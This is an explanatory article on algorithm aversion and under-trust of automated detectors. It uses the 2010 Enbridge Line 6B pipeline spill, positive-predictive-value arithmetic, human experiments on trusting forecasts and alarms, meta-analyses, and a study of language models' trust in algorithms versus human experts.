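# Algorithm aversion and under-trust of automated detection

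## What it means to under-trust a detector

An automated detector monitors data and sends an alert when the data suggest that a particular event is present, such as a leak in a pipeline, a tumour on an X-ray or an aircraft on a collision course. In most settings, a person then decides how to respond. People sometimes trust these alerts less than the detector's accuracy warrants. Writers on the subject call this algorithm aversion, disuse or under-trust, often as if the terms meant the same thing. It does the most harm when the detector picks up the event sooner than a person would, because an operator who rejects the alert or checks it at length loses the time that the detector saved.

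### A leak alarm in Michigan

On 25 July 2010, the pipeline company Enbridge was shutting down Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline, for a planned ten-hour stop. At 5:58 p.m., a segment of the pipe broke open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge ran the line from a control centre in Edmonton, where leak-detection software compared the expected flow in each section with flow meter readings. By 6:03 p.m., the operator's screen showed the alarm for the largest class of leak. Two minutes later, the analyst who interpreted such alarms attributed it to a bubble of vapour in the pipe. Engineers call this column separation, and it makes the software unreliable because its calculations are based on a pipe full of liquid. The alarm soon cleared by itself, as these alarms do once the oil stops moving, and nobody on that shift discussed it again.

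The night shift started the line at 4:04 a.m. and again at 7:20 a.m. Alarms sounded both times, and a second analyst blamed column separation too. Those two starts pumped about 683,000 gallons of oil into the broken pipe, 81% of the whole spill. Enbridge learned of the rupture at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the first leak alarm, when a gas utility worker called to report oil on the ground. Staff began closing valves within five minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the night in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

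### Four outcomes of an alert

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sorts people's responses to machine advice, such as a detector's alert, by whether the advice is correct and whether the person acts on it or rejects it.

| | Person acts on it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert is correct** | Correct use | Rejection of a correct alert |
| **Alert is wrong** | Automation bias (error of commission) | Correct rejection |

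Marshall belongs at the top right. For the bottom left, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was waiting for human approval and an operator approved firing on a wrongly identified target.

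Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which a person misses an event because the machine did not flag it. The grid leaves these out because no alert occurs. For example, a radar operator may overlook a target that the software failed to highlight, but might well have spotted it without the software.

### How often an alert is right

Whether rejecting an alert is a mistake depends a good deal on how often the detector's alerts are right. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain the event.

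| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The hit rate is the share of real events that trigger an alert, here 90 in 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that trigger an alert, here 90 in 900, or 10%. The person looking at an alert most needs to know the chance that it is correct, which neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate measures. This chance is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Here 90 of the 180 alerts are correct, so the PPV is only 50% even though the hit rate is 90%. If the event were rarer, the PPV would be lower.

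Designers can partly control these numbers by setting the alert threshold. A detector typically computes a score, such as the gap between expected and measured flow, and sends an alert when the score passes a set value. Lowering that value catches more real events but produces more false alarms. With a lower threshold, the detector above might catch 97 of the 100 events and raise 200 false alarms. Its hit rate would rise to 97%, and its PPV would fall to 33%. An operator who had learned to expect half the alerts to be real would now find two in three false, although only the threshold had changed.

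Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose paper *Humans and Automation* established much of the field's vocabulary, define disuse as the "neglect or underutilization of automation". They argue that false alarms commonly cause it, and trace it largely to how designers trade missed events against false alarms, often without considering the base rate. Disuse in their sense is a behaviour, which includes both switching a detector off and leaving it running but ignoring it.

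### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

In 2004, Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, distinguished between two ways of following a detector. Compliance is acting when it alerts, as when a pipeline operator stops the pumps at a leak alarm. Reliance is taking no action when it is silent, as when the same operator sees no alarm and skips a manual comparison of the oil pumped in with the oil delivered. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) attribute one form of automation bias, errors of commission, to undue compliance and the other, errors of omission, to undue reliance. An operator who under-trusts a detector may likewise reject its alerts or take precautions that its silence has made unnecessary.

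Ideally, compliance should follow the PPV, and reliance should follow the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct (810 in 820 in the table above). In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) found that the PPV can also affect reliance. They asked 60 students to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. In some blocks of trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared two seconds before the image, and the participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were correct, participants stopped using the green cues altogether, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

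The same experiment offers a fairly clean case of under-trust. Wiczorek and colleagues scored performance by d′, a measure of how well someone separates targets from non-targets, where zero is no better than chance. With the less accurate cues, participants scored 1.64 and 1.46 in the two blocks with cues. They would have scored 1.93 by ignoring the image and answering "threat" at every red cue and "no threat" at every green one. With the more accurate cues, they scored 2.05 and 2.39, but following the cues alone would have given 3.03. Participants did worse with both the cue and the image than they would have done with the cue alone, and the experimenters attribute this mainly to participants giving the cue too little weight. A laboratory task with instant feedback and equal penalties for both kinds of error differs greatly from work in a control room, but those features also make the finding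 easier to interpret, because no hidden harm from acting on a false alert could justify the caution.

### Bias, miscalibration and outcome

Algorithm aversion, under-trust and the rejection of a correct alert are different kinds of thing, and it takes different evidence to establish each.

Algorithm aversion is a bias against a source. A person shows it by giving an algorithm's output less weight than the same output from a human, or than their own judgement, when the algorithm's accuracy does not justify the difference. One way to demonstrate it is to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source. Under-trust is a miscalibration in which a person trusts the detector less than its measured accuracy warrants. Demonstrating it requires the detector's record and a measure of the person's trust, but no comparison with a human adviser. Rejecting a correct alert is an outcome, which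 anyone can establish afterwards by checking whether the event was real.

Under-trusting a detector, favouring people over machines, and rejecting correct alerts can each occur without the others. A nurse who discounts warnings from monitors and colleagues alike may under-trust the monitor without being averse to machines. A driver may give a sensor's warnings the weight its record supports and still, for no good reason, believe a passenger more. This driver is biased in favour of people but does not under-trust the sensor. An operator who would ignore any alert rejects no correct ones in a month without events, because there are none to reject.

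Published work does not always make these distinctions. In an experiment with West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues label every rejection of correct AI advice "algorithm aversion". They concede that this measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for keeping a first answer, such as confidence in it.

Accident histories raise the same difficulty. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Its AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The 2026 paper describes the crew as having rejected the system's output. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, which has the same lead author, says the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". If the crew never took in the reading, they could not have distrusted it, and a remedy aimed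 at trust would not have helped.

### When rejecting a correct alert is reasonable

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is correct, given everything the operator can see. Let *M* be the loss from ignoring a real event and *F* the loss from responding to a false alert. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If *p* is one half, acting is better whenever *M* is greater than *F*. If *p* is 1%, *M* has to be more than 99 times *F*. If *M* is smaller than that, rejecting the alert is the right decision, even if the alert turns out to be real.

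The first dismissal at Marshall was somewhat like this. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. That is an industry rule of thumb, not a measurement of Enbridge's software, but the control room staff also had their own reasons to doubt the alarm. Few of them had ever seen a rupture, and leak alarms were fairly common when a line was starting or stopping, as Line 6B was. The NTSB judged it "natural" for them to assume column separation. The assumption may still not have been fully justified, because Enbridge's own procedures required emergency calls to the field after three signs of a leak, and the evening's alarms arguably provided three: the leak alarm, a drop in suction pressure and the automatic shutdown of the Marshall pump station.

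By five in the morning, column separation had become much harder to defend as the explanation. Operators had been pumping for about an hour, at up to about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. Pressure just beyond Marshall had not risen above 3 pounds per square inch. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes elevation, and the land there is nearly flat. The software also displays the void left by a rupture as column separation, so that reading could not rule out a leak. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." Enbridge required operators to shut the line down if nobody could resolve such a problem within ten minutes. It had adopted this rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and instrument error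 and kept pumping for more than an hour. In the Marshall case, the shift went past the ten minutes, relying on a draft procedure that allowed extra time, and then restarted the line.

That is a serious failure to revise a belief, but it is weak evidence of a bias against machines. The analyst also dismissed a human's concern about a leak that morning, according to the terminal operator who raised it. The dozen rejections in one night were not independent judgements, since all the alarms concerned the same hole and were dismissed with the same explanation. Showing that the control room habitually under-trusted its software would require months of alarm records, including which alarms were real and what the staff did about each.

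Such a record can distinguish between operators who look alike after a single incident. The detector in the table of counts raised 180 alerts, of which 90 were correct. Two operators using it might both reject a correct alert in their first week. By the end, one might have rejected 80 alerts, of which 5 were correct, and the other 170, of which 82 were correct. The first operator's rejections were right 94% of the time, which means that this person was using other information to pick out the false alarms. Of the alerts the second operator rejected, 48% were real, almost the same share as among all alerts, so any checking this person did was of little use in identifying false alarms. If missing an event is worse than responding needlessly, the second operator's pattern is under-trust.

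### Why automation bias gets more attention

International texts on military AI focus on the opposite error, automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, endorsed by nearly 60 countries by October 2024, calls on states to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" by training personnel. A May 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that both documents single out this error, and argue that algorithm aversion can be equally harmful.

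They give two reasons for the imbalance. Current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, so the obvious worry is that people will believe them. People also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad, and ignoring an alert looks like inaction. This second reason fits a radiologist who passes over a flagged tumour better than it fits the cases above, in which the crew of the Vincennes fired missiles and Enbridge's staff turned on pumps.

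The way investigators classify accidents may also affect how much attention under-trust receives. An accident in which someone rejected a correct alert looks like ordinary human error, whereas if someone followed a machine that was wrong, investigators consider the machine's error from the start. The NTSB analysed the Marshall control room under team performance, training, procedures and tolerance for breaking them. The attention an error receives is separate from how often people make it. Rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice among both the West Point cadets and the members of the public with whom Kahn and colleagues compared them.

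## Losing confidence after seeing a machine err

Kahn and colleagues counted how often people reject correct advice, but the count doesn't explain why they reject it. Experiments provide good evidence for one reason, which is that people become less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when they also watch a person do worse.

### Betting on a forecast

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They read details from real business students' applications, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would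 determine their pay for all ten of the next students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

Before choosing, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate each one was, the second watched the model make 15 forecasts, the third did both, and a control group went straight to the choice.

The model predicted the students' results better than the participants did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model make smaller errors on average, yet people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it.

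The size of the effect varied with the setting, and the paper's significance tests limit how large it could have been. In Study 1, the share choosing the model was at most about 41 percentage points lower among people who had seen both sets of forecasts than among people who had not seen the model's. In Study 4, where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, the drop was at most about 24 points. Studies 3a and 3b were run online and asked participants to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The drops there were at most about 13 and 16 points, respectively. Among people in Study 3a who saw the model beat them, the drop was small enough to be due to chance, but the effect appeared again in Study 3b, which had 1,036 participants.

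Participants in Study 1 also rated their confidence and estimated how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles. The last column gives the actual rates, calculated from the average bonuses.

| | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw model's forecasts | Saw both | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in model (1–5)** | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 | |
| **Confidence in self (1–5)** | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 | |
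| **Estimated hits, model** | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| **Estimated hits, self** | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

Watching the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while watching a person err lowered confidence in the person in only one. This is the basis for the claim that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake. The experimenters did not match the mistakes one for one, but the person's errors were larger, which makes the finding stronger.

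Lost confidence does not explain the whole effect. In Study 1, participants' confidence in the model fell only to about the level of their confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

The estimates in the table also show that every group expected more hits from the model than it delivered, so these participants did not under-trust it in the sense of expecting too little. Most groups overestimated their own performance by at least as large a factor, and those who saw both sets of forecasts still expected the model to do slightly better than they would. The experiment therefore demonstrates algorithm aversion, a bias in the choice between two sources. An experimenter who had asked only whether people expected too little of the model would have concluded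 that they trusted it too much.

The group that saw only the model's forecasts most resembles a detector's operators. It was the only group to rate its own hit rate above the model's, at 33% against 28%. These people had seen the model's mistakes but none of their own. An operator who investigates each alert builds up a similarly one-sided record, because false alarms come to light straight away, while nothing records which events the operator would have missed without the detector.

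### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

More than a decade earlier, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) had found a similar loss of trust in a detection task. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* reports three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, who searched images for a target with an aid they believed to be either a machine or another person. The students rated the machine more favourably, but when they made decisions they were more likely to disregard its help than a person's, and they leaned towards their own judgement over both.

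*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies at the same university. Students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. That explanation raised their trust whether or not that trust was warranted.

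As in Study 1 of Dietvorst and colleagues, the students started with good expectations of the aid, saw it make errors, and then fell back on human judgement. The answers here were yes or no, so the students could see plainly that the aid had been wrong, whereas a forecast that is 20 percentiles out is still partly useful.

### The expectation of perfection

Dzindolet's group attributed the gap between ratings and behaviour to a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will perform perfectly or nearly so. Someone with this expectation treats an error as a sign that the machine is broken, but finds a colleague's error less informative because people expect colleagues to make mistakes.

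An operator who expects a machine to be nearly perfect can reasonably lose more confidence in it after one error than in a person who makes the same error. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a new detector works properly, and believes that a working detector errs once in 100 cases and a faulty one 30 times. After one error, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the detector works at 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30), or about 23%. Now suppose the operator is also 90% sure that a colleague is competent, but believes that competent colleagues err 10 times in 100 cases and incompetent ones 30 times. After one error, the probability that the colleague is competent is still 75%. The operator reasons correctly in both cases, and if working detectors in fact err 10 times in 100, the operator's only mistake was to believe that they err once.

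On the same assumptions, ten correct outputs in a row would bring confidence in the detector back to about 90%. But an operator who has switched the detector off, or stopped checking whether its alerts were right, would not see those correct results, so their confidence could not recover from that first error.

People's expectations of algorithms can be very high. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in Study 3b expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, but it got 6 right. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting about 2. Those who saw the model perform lowered their estimate for it to between 15 and 16, which was closer but still far too high.

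Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for another possible explanation, that people accept an algorithm is better on average but choose the human because only a human might get a case exactly right. Participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among the Study 3b participants who believed this, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it (55%) than those who had not (63%).

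Beliefs about learning may also contribute. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they expected a person to correct an error but the model to keep repeating it, it makes sense that they would forgive only the person. However, these ratings were exploratory, and none of the experiments varied whether the model could learn.

### Errors on easy cases

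A second explanation is that the loss of confidence depends on which cases the machine gets wrong. If a baggage scanner misses a knife lying on top of the clothes, the screener can see the mistake at once, and may well conclude that the scanner is also useless for harder cases, such as a knife hidden inside a laptop. This would be a fair inference about a human colleague, who usually makes more errors on harder cases. It is less safe for a machine, because the cases that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for people.

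In earlier experiments by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, people judged a system less accurate when its errors fell on tasks labelled easy, which supports part of this account. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also use such a system less in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents for each success.

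Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in a supplementary questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI somewhat more than failures on complex ones.

The bids also fit poorly with the idea that people overreact to errors. If the tool had kept the success rate it showed in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents over that 20-cent drop in value. The comparison is rough because success also depended on the participant's own instructions, and cautious people bid low. Still, these participants undervalued the tool most when it had made only one error, and they lowered their bids too little when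 it had made more.

There is better evidence that people have high expectations of machines than that errors on easy tasks reduce use more than other errors do. These two explanations are hard to separate for a detector, because operators mostly notice the errors they could have avoided themselves.

### Experiments in which people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference in six experiments. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The tasks included judging a visual image and predicting the popularity of songs. Participants knew nothing about how the algorithm worked.

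Several differences in design help reconcile this with the earlier results. Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, like the control group of Dietvorst and colleagues, who also had more confidence in the model than in themselves. The two papers disagree about what people do after they see errors, which Logg and colleagues did not set out to test.

The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser. When they made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Comparing Studies 1 and 4 of Dietvorst and colleagues suggests the same pattern, since participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because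 people in Study 4 still turned away from the model after seeing it err, even though they were not choosing between it and their own forecasts.

The response format also matters. Someone revising an estimate can take a little of the advice and keep most of the original answer, whereas a participant in the betting experiments had to stake the whole bonus on one source or the other. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Detector operators are closer to the conditions that produce aversion, because they are usually trained, choose between the machine and their own judgement, and see its errors.

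### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Reviewers have since pooled these studies and reported the difference between people's average response to AI and to a human, divided by the standard deviation. This value, *d*, is negative when people favour the human.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorted the studies by whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether they want treatment tailored to an individual. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and tailoring seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27), and preferred humans in all other cases (*d* = −0.50). The studies include those by Dzindolet's group, Dietvorst and Logg, so the review summarizes the dispute and doesn't test it with new data.

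Most detectors, such as smoke alarms, do not need to be tailored to the individual, so perceived capability matters most. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports results separately for tasks where tailoring is unimportant. With outliers removed, the average effect for these tasks was 0.27 (a preference for AI) where AI seemed more capable and −0.47 (aversion) where it did not. These figures compare different tasks, so they do not show how a person loses confidence in a particular machine. But they fit the idea that visible errors matter because they weaken the belief that the machine is more capable, and the preference for machines depends on that belief. Even for tasks of this kind where AI seemed more capable, the analysis implies that about 80% of new studies would find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion.

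*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a review of a partly different set of experiments, reports a much smaller average effect, with a *d* of −0.15 across 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. The two averages are compatible because averaging over situations in which people prefer machines and situations in which they prefer humans gives a figure near zero. The individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53.

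Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 for each later year of publication, with other study features held constant. If that continued, the average reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years, although the trend could reflect changes in what researchers choose to study. People accepted AI more readily when it gave advice than when it acted by itself, which suggests they would more readily accept a detector that only raises an alert than one that also applies the brakes. Reluctance was stronger in behaviour than in attitudes. Only 7 of the 287 effects came from real settings, so the average mostly describes hypothetical choices.

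The person's role may also help explain the mixed results. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises a further meta-analysis, people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it to come from a human, while bystanders who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. An operator who must answer for a shutdown is a decision-maker with a lot at stake. A survey of public attitudes to automated leak detection, or even one that asks operators about it in general terms, could easily miss the reluctance operators feel when an alert sounds.

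### From forecasts to alerts

People may prefer algorithmic advice and still not act on it. Suppose an operator puts the chance of a leak at 10%, and an alert should raise that to 60%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, covering 129 datasets, found that people moved 37% of the way towards advice from sources described neutrally, and 48% when the description suggested high quality. Those shifts would take the operator to about 29% or 34%. If a missed leak and a needless shutdown were equally bad, acting would make sense only above 50%, so the operator would reject the alert in both cases.

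Taking half the advice captures part of the benefit when the advice is a numerical estimate, but may capture none when it is an alert. An operator could trust a detector more than a colleague, as Logg and colleagues' participants did, and still leave the pumps running. The result depends on how bad a missed leak is compared with an unnecessary stop. If a missed leak were three times as bad, the threshold for stopping would be 25%, and even the smaller shift would be enough.

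Some of this resistance has little to do with machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), people screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants largely disregarded both advisers. This is under-trust if the advisers were better than the screeners believed, but it is weak evidence of aversion to algorithms. Giving the aid a human voice or name might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

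High accuracy does not remove the problem. People using automated aids often perform worse than they would if they combined their own judgement with the aid's in the statistically ideal way. Bartlett and McCarley studied this in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, using aids that gave the right yes-or-no answer 93% of the time. The statistical model in the admissions task came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer only 18% of the time, so participants who watched it saw it miss on about four trials in five. The size of their reaction may therefore not apply to a detector that seldom errs. An operator's experience may be closer to theirs when the event is rare and false alarms keep recurring.

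The two settings differ most in time pressure. Participants in the betting experiments had no time limit, and they chose a source before seeing the forecasts their choice would apply to. That is more like deciding to switch a detector off, or a crew's settled habit of ignoring it, than like responding in the half minute after an alarm. A person who has lost confidence in a detector might reject its alert immediately or spend the half minute looking for confirmation. The betting experiments measured only the choice of source, so they do not show which is more likely.

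### Language models as judges of advice

Organisations can have a language model, as well as a person, review a detector's output and decide what to pass on. Such models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of suspicion of algorithms. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether the models reproduce this suspicion.

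In mid-2024, researchers asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease and recommending music. Each model's average rating was 5 to 31 points higher for the human. The researchers then adapted the betting experiment by showing each model ten past cases, with an expert's predictions, an algorithm's predictions and the real outcomes, and telling it to bet $100 on one of the two for the next case. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The expert was the more accurate one in half the trials, and the algorithm was in the other half.

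This time the models favoured the algorithm. When predicting student performance, they bet on it 70% of the time, where the ideal was 50%. For heart disease, they bet on the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no choice in the rest. The preference largely vanished when the researchers relabelled both predictors as algorithms, so the labels had caused it. The students in Dzindolet's 2002 experiments had done the reverse: they rated machines more highly but disregarded them in practice. A model's stated trust is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat an alert.

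Unlike the human version, the betting test had no comparison group that didn't see the predictors' records, so it can't show whether seeing an error lowers trust in an algorithm more than trust in a person. It can show whether a model picks the more accurate predictor, and those results changed quickly. When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, average trust ratings for humans and algorithms were nearly equal, and the bets mostly went to the better predictor. For the smaller models, the estimated chance of backing a human expert who had the better record rose from about 31% to 93%. The bets still leaned slightly towards algorithms, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

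## False alarms and rare events

A detector that seldom errs can still send mostly false alerts. If the event is rare enough, even a tiny error rate on the many ordinary cases produces more false alarms than there are real events. Operators learn that alerts are usually false, and many then respond more slowly or less often, even to correct alerts. This is known as the cry-wolf effect.

### Why most alerts about a rare event are false

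Bayes' rule gives the PPV from the base rate *b*, the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f*. Of all the cases a detector examines, a share *bh* are real events that trigger an alert, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are non-events that trigger one. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and one case in 1,000 contains the event. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 real events, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms, 1% of the other 99,900 cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 9%.

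The odds that an alert is correct are the odds of the event beforehand multiplied by *h*/*f*. Here the event's odds are 1 to 999 and *h*/*f* is 99, so the odds that an alert is correct are about 1 to 10. The multiplier depends on the detector, but the starting odds depend on where it is installed. A manufacturer that tests this detector on a sample in which half the cases contain the event will correctly find that 99% of alerts are right, while a customer who sees the event in 1 of every 1,000 cases will find that about 9% are.

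Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with a simulated alarm that always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. By changing only the base rate, from about 5% to about 82%, they produced positive predictive values (PPVs) from 10% to 90%.

### The price of fewer false alarms

If the false alarm rate in the worked example fell to 0.1% and the hit rate stayed at 99%, there would be about 100 false alarms for 99 correct alerts, and the PPV would rise to about 50%. Keeping the hit rate that high would take a better detector, such as one with a second sensor, because raising the alert threshold on the existing detector would make it miss more real events.

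How many it loses depends on how far the scores of events and non-events overlap. A common model assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, raising the threshold of the detector above would have these effects per 100,000 cases:

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Real events missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1 | 999 | 9% |
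| 0.1% | 94% | 6 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 18 | 10 | 89% |

Moving from the first row to the second means about 900 fewer false alarms and five more missed events. If operators acted on every alert, this change would be worthwhile only if a missed event were less than about 180 times as bad as a needless response. A weaker detector would miss more additional events for the same reduction in false alarms. One that caught 90% of events at a false alarm rate of 1% would catch only about 70% at 0.1%.

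Designers who fear missed events tend to set the alert threshold low. They assume that people will act on the alerts, but people often don't.

### Matching and all-or-nothing responding

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how people responded to alerts that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most participants responded to alerts at a rate that roughly matched the share that were correct, a pattern called probability matching. About one participant in ten responded to every alert when 75% were correct or to none when 25% were.

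Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell correct alerts from false ones. If 30% of alerts are correct and the operator acts on a random 30% of them, the operator is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Ignoring every alert would be right 70% of the time, and acting on every alert is better still if missing an event is bad enough. A random mixture of these two policies never does better than the better one.

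It also means a designer can't assume that operators will respond to more real events if the detector catches more of them. In the first row of the table, operators who matched would act on 9% of alerts and so respond to about 9 of the 100 real events. In the second row, they would respond to about 46, even though the detector catches fewer.

Group averages can suggest matching, where people follow alerts about as often as the alerts are correct, even when few individuals do this. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students perform a tracking task while a detector warned of people in a drone's photographs. About 70% of its alerts were correct. The share of alerts that students followed without looking at the photographs rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last, so the group seemed to be drifting towards 70%. But in that last quarter,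 about three-quarters of the students were split almost evenly between following more than 90% of alerts without looking and following fewer than 10% that way. The under-10% group includes students who looked at the photographs first, so its size overstates how many ignored the detector.

Manzey and colleagues found a similar mixture in their first experiment, in which participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system monitored the quality of passing containers. They practised with the system and then saw a table of its true error rates. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one. When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, most participants responded to nearly all of them. Among the 35 participants for whom only 10%, 30% or 50% of alarms were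 correct, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to practically every one.

The 16 participants who ignored the alarms did nothing wrong under the experiment's scoring. Both errors carried the same penalty, so ignoring every alarm earned the most points at PPVs of 10% and 30% and was no disadvantage at 50%. It also left more time for the arithmetic, and the groups with low PPVs did better on it. The participants who lost points did so by responding too often. Nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms when most of them were correct, so this experiment shows a strong cry-wolf effect but hardly any under-trust.

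### What happens when people can check

Most operators can check other information, such as a pressure reading or a camera image, before deciding. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 new participants could open a display that always showed whether the alarm was right. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. No participant ignored more than 90% of alarms at any positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct), and checking was the most common response in every group except the one with a PPV of 90%. Participants with the lowest PPV, 10%, made the right decision after 98% of alarms, compared with 82% for those with a PPV of 70%, because the latter more often acted without checking.

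Participants accepted a 10% risk of responding needlessly but checked to avoid a 10% risk of missing an event, although the same number of points was at stake. The experimenters had expected people to check most when an alarm was as likely to be right as wrong, and least when they could be fairly sure either way. Checking reduced participants' performance on the other task. In the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, they completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 when checking had been impossible.

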